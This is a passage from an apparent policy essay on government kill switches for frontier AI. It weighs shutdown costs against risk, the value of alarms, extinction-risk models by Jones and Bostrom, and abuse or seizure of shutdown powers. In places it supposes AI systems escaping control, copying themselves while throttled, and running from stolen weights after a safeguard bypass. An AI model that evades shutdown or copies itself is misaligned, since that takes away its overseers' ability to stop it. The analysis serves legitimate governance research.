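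The government in effect exempted some defenders when it approved Mythos 5 for selected American organisations on June 26, four days before it lifted the controls. This gave them back the stronger tool, but it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so a stolen account would have been more valuable to an attacker. The approval came 14 days after the order, which would be too late to help against an attack as quick as the one on Hugging Face. An exemption for defenders therefore has to be ready before the crisis, with a list of who qualifies.

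Each added exemption also makes the shutdown less reliable. Suppose every exempt organisation has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control of its copy of the AI while the order is in force. The chance that at least one does so is about 1 percent with 10 organisations and 63 percent with 1,000. Banks, airlines and pharmacies could all make a reasonable case for exemption, and an official who considered each request alone might approve too many.

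### Practice shutdowns

In a practice shutdown, a hospital or power company switches off its AI for a few hours on a day it has chosen, and staff do the work themselves while managers note what goes wrong. This would test the switch and the fallback together and show which written procedures are out of date. It reduces safety only slightly, because the authority can still stop every copy.

An organisation that worked without AI one day in twenty would lose about 5 percent of what it gains from the technology. In medicine, part of that loss would fall on patients if doctors missed something the software would have caught, so a hospital might start with simulated cases or have the AI check the results afterwards.

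Nobody knows how much unaided practice it takes to keep a skill. The Polish centres performed 648 of their 1,382 later examinations, nearly half, without AI, but their unaided detection rate still fell. If lost skill caused the fall, occasional drills are unlikely to prevent such a loss.

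## When a shutdown is worth its cost

An official deciding whether to shut down a model has to weigh fairly certain losses like these against a danger that may not exist. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the loss if it is real and nobody acts, *e* the probability that the shutdown order works, and *C* the cost of the shutdown.

If the official does nothing, the expected loss is *pL*. If the official orders a shutdown, society loses *C* in every case and also loses *L* if the danger is real and the order fails, so the expected loss is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. The order is the better choice when *peL* exceeds *C*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds the threshold *C*/(*eL*).

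### A worked example

The numbers in this example and its variations below are illustrative. If a shutdown would cost $50 billion, the danger would cost $5 trillion, and the order has a 50 percent chance of working, the threshold is 50 ÷ (0.5 × 5,000), or 2 percent.

Now suppose that people have come to depend on the system more, so a shutdown would cost $100 billion, and that copies have spread, so an order would work only one time in ten. The threshold rises to 20 percent. Greater dependence doubles it and the spread of copies multiplies it by five, so in this example an authority would gain more from keeping track of copies than from reducing dependence.

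The rule treats a 2 percent chance of losing $5 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $100 billion. People who buy insurance don't reason that way, and a cautious authority might act somewhat below the threshold. The rule also assumes that officials choose only once. In practice they can wait for better evidence, but *e* may fall while they wait.

### How much an alarm proves

Officials cannot observe *p* directly, so they have to infer it from warning signs. Suppose that one case in 1,000 is dangerous, and that an alarm goes off in 90 percent of dangerous cases and 1 percent of harmless ones. Among 100,000 cases, the 100 dangerous ones produce 90 alarms and the 99,900 harmless ones produce 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8 percent, come from dangerous cases.

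That meets the first threshold but not the second. An authority that acted on every alarm would order about 12 shutdowns for each real danger it caught. At $50 billion each, those shutdowns would cost about $600 billion and prevent an expected loss of $2.5 trillion. If society depended more on machine intelligence and more copies of the systems existed, the shutdowns would cost $1.2 trillion and prevent an expected loss of only $500 billion.

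The result depends heavily on how common real dangers are. If one case in 10,000 were dangerous, the chance of real danger after the same alarm would be less than 1 percent, which is below both thresholds. Nobody knows the true rate, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count.

A second positive result, from an equally accurate check, would raise the probability from 8 to 89 percent if the two checks' mistakes were independent. But two tests of the same model may make the same mistakes, and then the second result would raise the probability much less.

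False alarms also affect whether the next order works. In this example, about 11 false alarms occur for every real one. Engineers who have seen several may be slower to act, and customers may set up private copies to avoid another interruption. If each false alarm reduced *e* by a tenth, 14 of them would raise the threshold from 2 percent to almost 9 percent, and the alarm would no longer justify a shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) similarly warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people who think an early pause in AI development was pointless may refuse a later one that they need, though he offers no data on this.

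### Shutdowns during another crisis

A shutdown costs more when people need the system most. If the $50 billion shutdown would cost $200 billion during a large cyberattack because defenders would lose their tools, the threshold probability for ordering it rises from 2 percent to 8 percent, which is about the probability that a single alarm implies.

The attack may also change how likely an alarm is to be real. An alarm is stronger evidence than usual if the AI could plausibly be behind the attack. If the AI and the attack are unrelated, however, the confusion may set off more false alarms. Doubling the false-alarm rate to 2 percent would cut the probability that an alarm is real to about 4 percent, and the shutdown would no longer be worth its cost.

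A throttle may then be the better order. The same rule determines whether it beats doing nothing, using the throttle's own cost and chance of success. A shutdown beats a throttle only if the extra protection is worth the extra cost, which requires *p* to exceed (*C*ₛ − *C*ₜ)/((*e*ₛ − *e*ₜ)*L*), where *s* is the shutdown and *t* the throttle. The table assumes that a throttle works 30 percent of the time and a shutdown 50 percent, and that *p* is 8.3 percent after an alarm in both situations.

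| | Ordinary day | During a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of throttle | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| Cost of shutdown | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| Expected net benefit of throttle | $119 billion | $104 billion |
| Expected net benefit of shutdown | $157 billion | $7 billion |
| Probability above which a shutdown is better | 4.5 percent | 18 percent |

On an ordinary day, the official should order the shutdown. During the cyberattack, the throttle is much better than a shutdown, which is slightly better than doing nothing. A throttle also gives officials time to investigate, and they can order a shutdown later if the evidence becomes more alarming. This advantage disappears if the system can use the time to copy itself.

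*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a more general argument for gradual control. In its model, people learn about a technology's dangers both by expanding its use and by waiting. Expansion is irreversible, and waiting delays the benefits. A firm decides how fast to expand, but it may ignore some of the harm to society or keep an outsized share of the gains. The regulator does not know how much the firm knows.

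Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case result. The regulator works out how far it would expand the technology on the evidence so far, forbids the firm to go further, and revises the limit as it learns more. If the firm expands more slowly than the limit allows, it may be preserving the chance to stop after bad news, and society benefits from that caution too. The proof supports limits on how fast AI spreads, but it is little help in deciding whether to switch off a running system, because the model does not allow a technology's scale to decrease.

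### Whose losses count

The answer also depends on whose losses go into *C* and *L*. If only a tenth of the $5 trillion loss would fall on the country that hosts the system, a government that counted only its own citizens would use an *L* of $500 billion, and its threshold would be 20 percent instead of 2. Ignoring foreigners' losses can also lead a government to underestimate *C*, as it would have with the June export controls, which barred only foreign nationals from Anthropic's models.

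A dollar total doesn't show who bears the losses. A shutdown that protects a whole population may do much of its harm to a hospital's patients. The total also requires putting a dollar value on deaths. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At that value, a loss of $5 trillion could represent 500,000 deaths. If officials set lower values for people in poorer countries, as some analysts do, the same number of deaths there would justify less action.

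### If the loss is human extinction

At $10 million each, eight billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion. A $50 billion shutdown that works half the time is therefore worth its cost if the chance of losing all those lives without it is greater than about one in 800,000.

Counting future generations lowers the threshold much further. Bostrom estimated in 2013 that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. This implies a loss of at least 10¹⁶ lives from extinction, most of them in the future. On this argument, the threshold falls to one in a trillion, so almost any chance of extinction would justify a shutdown.

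One objection is that nobody can estimate such small probabilities. An official cannot tell a one-in-a-trillion danger from one a thousand times less likely, and could imagine almost any powerful technology leading to extinction. The argument would then justify shutting down nearly everything. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65, recalls in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) writing ten years earlier that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking the 2013 estimate literally as a guide to policy.

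A second difficulty is that a shutdown may also create a risk of extinction. It could provoke a war between nuclear powers, or remove AI that would have helped to stop an engineered pandemic. If the shutdown adds a probability *q* of extinction, the rule becomes *peL* > *C* + *qL*. When *L* is enormous, *C* hardly matters. The size of *L* doesn't favor either choice, because the future is at stake in both, so the official has to compare *pe* with *q*. If extinction by AI has a probability of one in 1,000 and the shutdown works half the time, the shutdown is worth ordering only if it adds a risk of extinction from other causes of less than one in 2,000.

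Waiting is also risky if humanity faces other threats that advanced AI could reduce. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these threats against the danger of AI. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that actors who care mainly about their own survival would accept a higher risk.

Other critics reject giving special weight to future people. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the argument to Bostrom's earlier essay "Astronomical Waste" and disputes that AI needs a different framework from other policy questions.

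The danger still matters when future people are left out. By Jones's figures, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head in the United States. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. In the published version of his model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even with no value placed on future generations. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who discussed the paper at a conference, called it admirably bold but stressed the huge uncertainty about its inputs. Jones's argument also supports spending on safety in general, and a shutdown is only one form that spending could take.

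A single shutdown would rarely remove a danger of extinction, because someone else could build a similar system a year later. To prevent that, an authority would need to halt AI development for years, and the losses would include the economic growth and medical progress that better AI would have brought.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks when such progress is worth a risk of extinction. An economics journal published a version of the paper in 2024. In his simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the 1 percent figure.

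He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption per person. A 1 percent chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. AI adds 10 percent, so society should continue using it. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and their lives more. Once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, the gain no longer outweighs the risk, and they should stop.

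How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, however much people consume. Society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1, society should not run the AI at all in either case.

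In Jones's second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting, so a permanent halt is better if the real risk is greater.

| γ | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
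|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more wealth. Longer life justifies a much larger risk, because it directly offsets the risk of death. Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 1.9 to 27 percent when γ is 3.

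Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, since more is at stake. If AI also lengthens life, all later generations benefit, and in one of Jones's examples the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent. Part of the increase comes from counting the larger population that longer lives produce.

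A commenter on LessWrong, in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, objects that the caution is largely assumed, since anyone who puts little value on an enormously wonderful future will not risk much to reach it. This fairly describes the cases with a high γ, and Jones presents γ as one of the most important assumptions. He finds a γ of 1 or less unappealing, because people should then accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption.

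Jones also leaves out safety research, and he notes that delaying AI until the risk is lower may be best. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds safety progress during a pause. A coding error affected the original results, and the corrected version from August 2025 shows that a pause is optimal for some inputs.

### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

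In a 2026 paper, Bostrom treats longer life as the only benefit of launching superintelligence and counts only the interests of people alive now. He assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would cure ageing. People have about 40 years left on average, which would rise to about 1,400 at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching at once has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

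This result depends on the 1,400-year figure. If AI raised the average remaining life only to 60 years, the result would be 33 percent. The calculation also compares launching immediately with never launching, but few people would launch immediately at a 90 percent risk if waiting could make it safer.

Bostrom's next model therefore allows a delay. People die at 2.5 percent a year while they wait, and safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. It is worth waiting as long as the research improves people's chances by more than ordinary deaths reduce them. The best delay is

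*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*P*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *P*₀ is the risk today, *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the logarithm is negative, the best delay is zero. For an initial risk of 50 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
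| 1 percent | None | 50 percent |
| 10 percent | 9.4 years | 19 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3 percent |

Waiting is useless if progress is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast. Giving less weight to distant years justifies a longer delay, because the centuries of extra life count for less. Expecting a much better life after the launch justifies a shorter one.

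Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can then test the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and pausing there, often for months or a few years. He would extend the pause if the system kept failing tests and shorten it if other dangers, such as new biological weapons, were growing. People could also wait longer if medicine found a way to slow ageing without machine intelligence.

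Häggström's main objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he points out that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

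In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or claim to endorse it all things considered. The paper says that the analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. The 97 percent figure is therefore not a recommendation, but how much weight a government should give the result remains open.

Consent would be hard to get because people's interests differ even within Bostrom's framework. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, his formula gives a best delay of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60. If a government chose the average, the younger person would have to accept more risk than they should want, and the older one would probably die before the delay ended.

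### Using the time well

Bostrom takes the speed of safety progress as given, but it depends partly on what developers do during a halt. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a company that divides its growing supply of compute among serving customers, building more capable models and doing safety research. Running existing models and building stronger ones both create danger. A halt stops only the danger from building, so a company that spends the halt serving customers still faces the danger from running its existing models and learns nothing that would make the next model safer.

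Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, bases the risk of full-speed AI development on an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, humans have a 75 percent chance of irreversibly losing control during 18 months of very rapid progress. In one of Gan's plans, the company first puts all its compute into safety research, then carries out the development it had postponed. Because its compute has grown in the meantime, the development takes a smaller share of it and the safety work can continue. Under this plan, the risk falls to 8 percent.

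For customers, the plan begins with a two-year shutdown. They lose all the value of the company's services during those two years, and 13 percent of it over the full five years. The 13 percent figure only adds up the monthly value of services, so it leaves out the extra harm of stopping suddenly when people have no fallback. If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, a cheaper plan needs only seven and a half months of concentrated work, and customers lose about 4 percent over five years.

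Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, and a regulator would have to set the rules before finding out. Gan calculates that if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as in his main scenario, no plan can keep the danger below his monthly limit without delaying development by more than a year. An authority would then have to accept either a longer delay or a greater risk.

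## The dangers of giving one authority this power, and the alternatives

Governments do not always aim to protect the public, and they do not always give up powers once a danger has passed. Comparing a shutdown's expected costs and benefits assumes that whoever gives the order will do both. Bostrom made the best-known argument for creating a very strong authority despite these risks, though his argument was not mainly about AI.

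### Bostrom's case for strong global governance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no technology can be uninvented. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky in this.

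Bostrom's first premise is that such a technology may exist. Under his hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world governs itself very differently. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

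The second premise is that ordinary governance cannot stop everyone who might use the technology. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is over 8,000. He estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because a few people with a sufficiently destructive technology could still cause a catastrophe. Secrecy only delays the danger, since other scientists will rediscover the idea. States can be just as dangerous if each gains by acting first. In Bostrom's AI example, a developer that is winning a race may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a more reckless rival.

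He concludes that general protection would require two new capacities: policing that can stop almost any individual, and global governance that can stop any state. To illustrate the policing, he describes a device that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. The system would take years to build, but warning of a threat might come only hours or days ahead, so the system would have to exist before anyone knew it was necessary.

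### Objections to the premises

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts the first premise, that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and warns against relying too much on governance. The urn is also misleading in one respect, because researchers often have some idea of what their work could lead to. If they foresee a black ball, they can choose not to draw it, which takes much less policing. Bostrom accepts that people sometimes get such clues, and he recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones.

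Better defences might also weaken the second premise, since a government need not stop every attacker if most attacks fail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a pessimistic assessment of this approach, because defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. Another possibility is to monitor a few suppliers, as Bostrom suggests for DNA synthesis. Frontier AI resembles DNA synthesis more than glass and batteries, because training takes thousands of scarce chips. Inspectors in data centres could do much of the monitoring without watching the public, at least until better algorithms make dangerous training possible on fewer machines.

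Even if both premises are true, they justify only a narrow power. Bostrom's argument supports stopping acts that nearly everyone condemns, and his definition mentions actions that more than 99 percent of the population strongly oppose. Releasing an engineered virus meets that standard, but building a more capable AI does not, since a poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier found that only half of American adults want development paused. The hypothesis therefore supports a power to stop a system that is attacking people better than it supports a permanent cap.

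Bostrom himself warns that stronger social control could help despots survive rebellions, and that people who know they are being recorded may stop saying anything unpopular. He also warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because a regime with a harmful ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. Even a surveillance system that was built but left switched off would create "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for the next person who wanted it. But he thinks a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. He gives no overall verdict and suggests starting with partial measures, such as closer oversight of biotechnology.

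### Use against rivals and critics

Egypt's government cut off almost all internet access for about five days in early 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak. This is one of the clearest cases of a government using a shutdown power against its critics. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is less clear, but it involves an AI company and a claim of national security.

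Anthropic refused to let the US military use its chatbot, Claude, for surveillance in the United States or for autonomous weapons. In response, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. According to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, these laws are meant to protect military systems from enemy sabotage, and no American company had publicly received the label before. The designation shut Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts, and executives said it could cost the company billions of dollars.

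Two courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism. The *Anthropic v. DoW Summary Judgment Order* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its AI suppliers but calls the broader measures "illegal and baseless". On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the supply chain risk designation under the other law. The majority said the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national-security functions, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The government has maintained throughout that it acted because Anthropic rejected contract terms, not because of the company's views on safety.

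The designation did not switch anything off, so the case is only indirect evidence about a kill switch. But it shows how hard it is to tell a security concern from a grudge. Judges had months to consider the matter and still disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully. In an emergency, a company would have to obey before it could dispute the government's motives.

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also raised suspicions of a vendetta. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers its legal basis plausible and the facts unclear. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the reported bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the weaknesses exposed by the bypass were minor. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable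 abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the order. This is consistent with a vendetta, but the government may instead have seen evidence about one model and not the others.

### Exempting the authority's own AI

A government can call a supplier dangerous and still want its product. In a ruling reported in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after labelling the company a risk.

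The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is an older example of the same temptation. It recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to build nuclear weapons. The five promised to negotiate disarmament, but more than half a century later they all still have their weapons. Bostrom's proposals could allow something similar, since he suggests that a global institution could keep a nuclear arsenal in case a state broke the rules.

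An authority can defend exempting itself from the limit on the grounds that it may need capable AI to hunt down a rogue system, as Vermeer's study suggests. But capable AI also does the work of analysts, officials and eventually soldiers, so if only the authority keeps it, the authority becomes stronger relative to the people who are supposed to restrain it. That gap would widen each year of the limit if the authority's own researchers kept working.

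### A limit that nobody lifts

Emergency measures often outlive their emergencies. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Parliament extended it six times and wrote several of its powers into ordinary law before it ended two years later. India cut off the internet in Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019, and high-speed mobile service did not fully return for 18 months.

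The June controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so an order against AI can end quickly. But in that case the developer wanted its product back and had public support from many security professionals. A long halt would have fewer determined opponents, because nobody would yet depend on the systems it prevented. It might also block the research that could show those systems were safe. Officials also have a reason to leave a limit in place, since they would be blamed if something went wrong after they lifted it but are rarely blamed for benefits lost by keeping it.

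A global authority would carry a greater risk of becoming permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a global government would have no competition from other states and could use AI to keep itself in place, so its constitution might last for an extremely long time. People under a bad national policy can see that another country does better without it, but a global policy would remove that comparison.

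### Seizure of the switch

An intruder who gained control of a kill switch could use it for blackmail, or to disable an opponent's defences at the start of an attack. Nobody has yet hijacked a switch for AI, but intruders have taken over similar systems. In 2004 and 2005, unknown hackers activated the wiretapping function that Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges had so that police could carry out court orders. They used it to listen to more than 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's.

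Insiders are also a threat. Bostrom notes that the leaders of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Encryption and network security would not have prevented this, because the people who seized the briefcases were senior officials.

Chip licences like those Aguirre proposes carry this risk too. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a similar 2024 plan. The researchers behind that plan warned that criminals could target such a switch, according to Slashdot. Even without an attack, if chips stop whenever a renewal fails to arrive, a long enough breakdown at the regulator would stop every chip it licenses.

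How much an intruder could gain by taking over a shutdown system depends on its design. Under Lieu's bill, each company would keep its own controls, so an intruder would have to break into several companies or forge a convincing order to each. A single global switch would be faster to use in a real emergency, which would also make it more valuable to steal.

### How unrestrained AI concentrates power

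Supporters of a central authority can reply that leaving AI alone may also put too much power in too few hands. The best models are very expensive to develop, which favours large companies and rich states. Rulers and employers have always needed other people's cooperation, and soldiers or officials can refuse an order. A government that could replace them with obedient AI would need much less consent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that rapid growth could make one country or coalition more powerful than the rest of the world combined, which would create a world government without a treaty.

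In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of AI-powered tyranny, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Doing nothing is not neutral, but that supports only some kinds of limit. A halt that applied equally to every leading developer would spread power more widely by letting others catch up, while a halt on only half of them would help the other half pull ahead. A government that already has the most capable AI would gain even more from an off switch that worked only on its rivals. Concern about concentrated power is therefore a reason to restrain the strongest developers, including governments, and to oppose a limit that exempts them.

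### Safeguards and their effect on speed

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on vetoes over military research, acknowledges that governments could capture a veto and use it to suppress inconvenient work. It recommends a narrow scope, predefined triggers and independent review. Predefined triggers can make an authority faster as well as safer, because officials only have to check whether a listed event has happened. However, they don't cover dangers that nobody thought to list.

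Requiring several bodies to approve an order makes abuse harder but can cause delay. Suppose that each of three bodies has a 1 percent chance of approving an unjustified stop and a 90 percent chance of approving a justified one within an hour. If they decide independently, the results are:

| Approvals required | Chance that an unjustified stop goes ahead | Chance that a justified stop goes ahead within an hour |
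|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Any two | 0.03 percent | 97 percent |
| All three | 0.0001 percent | 73 percent |

Requiring two of the three to agree makes the system much safer and only slightly slower. The safety gain would be much smaller if all three relied on the same intelligence report or answered to the same president. Buterin's soft pause is one of the fastest options in the table, but it gives each of its three signatories, and anyone who gains control of one, the power to stop every covered chip.

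Expiry dates force the authority to justify itself again, and they do not delay the first order. But the Iran emergency shows how routine renewal can become. Renewal would be a stronger check if a body other than the one that issued the order had to approve it. If that body were a legislature, however, deadlock could let an order lapse while the danger remains.

Courts don't delay an order if they review it only after it takes effect, but their ruling may come too late to help the company. Anthropic filed its California lawsuit on March 9, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals*. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures 17 days later and gave her main ruling after 171 days. If Anthropic had sued over the June order on the day it arrived and won at the same pace, relief would have come one day before the government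 lifted the controls. HSF Kramer's *License to model* reports that the company chose to cooperate instead, so no court decided whether that order was lawful.

A judge on call could approve an order within hours, as judges do with urgent search warrants. That would be fast enough for a slow danger but might be too slow for an attack already under way. Winning in court also does not always restore service immediately. In January 2020 India's Supreme Court ruled that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely and had to publish its orders, yet Kashmir waited almost 13 more months for full-speed mobile data.

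Publishing reasons would cause little delay if officials could do it a day or so after acting. In the June order, the Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted all foreign nationals, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out. The letter did not explain which military uses the models enabled. A published explanation might have cleared up the mismatch or exposed a mistake. Officials would sometimes have to withhold technical details until the weakness was fixed, so a reasonable compromise would be to publish a short summary and give judges a full account.

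Legal limits on the authority do not slow it down in the cases the law covers, and without them a power tends to grow. For example, Rozenshtein notes that export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, which is why the House passed a bill in January to extend them. In June the Commerce Department restricted that kind of use under the existing rules. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a narrower remedy for the Pentagon dispute, a clause in a defence bill that would prohibit labelling a domestic company a supply-chain risk because it declined contract terms. A law on shutdowns could similarly forbid selective orders and require the government to stop its own copies of a dangerous model.

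In his June essay, published days before the order against his company, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. He also called for measures against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

### Voluntary pacing

Companies could also slow down without an authority forcing them to. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Agreement on pace is harder to get, and a few days later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

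Alaga and Schuett's earlier paper, *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a more specific scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and, if a model fails, both its developer and other companies pause. This would penalize honesty less, because a company that reported a bad result would not fall behind. However, competitors that agree to slow down may need protection from antitrust law.

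In an emergency, a willing company can stop its own system faster than any official could order it to, and an evaluator on the premises might notice the trouble sooner. OpenAI's pauses in August and September show that a leading developer will sometimes stop even when stopping sets it back. But OpenAI let the hacking tests continue after the first alert in June, so a developer may also choose not to stop. One company also cannot stop another. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* warns that a developer who spots a serious problem in a competitor's system could need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them. ControlAI campaigns for government switches, but the Hugging Face breach supports its point, since the victim did not know which company to call.

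### The White House Accord

Later in September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord. It relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, but does not rule out regulation, AP reports. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

The voluntary accord covers several of the companies most likely to build a dangerous system, and journalists and investors can hold them to their public promises. External auditors could also find problems that a company's own staff had missed or played down. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that overseeing models gets harder as they become more powerful. However, the accord cannot force a signatory to stop a system in an emergency,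 and it does not bind companies that did not sign or people running stolen weights.

### Liability and audits

Liability gives developers a reason to be careful without requiring an official to decide which systems are safe. It works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion releases a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. Even under a strict law, it would have too little reason to spend on safety.

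During an emergency, liability gives a company a reason to stop its system quickly, since each hour adds to the damages. It could also tempt managers to hide the problem, unless concealment increased the penalty. Victims can ask a court to order a company to stop its system, but they first have to know whose system is attacking them.

Compulsory audits would do more to prepare for an emergency. An auditor could test whether a company can shut its models down, check that its list of copies is complete, and watch a fallback being used. With such an audit, OpenAI might have known about the saved version it overlooked in July. Because the work would happen beforehand, it would not delay a shutdown and could make one faster. But an auditor who found a dangerous system still running could only urge the company to stop it or report it to someone with the power to order a shutdown.
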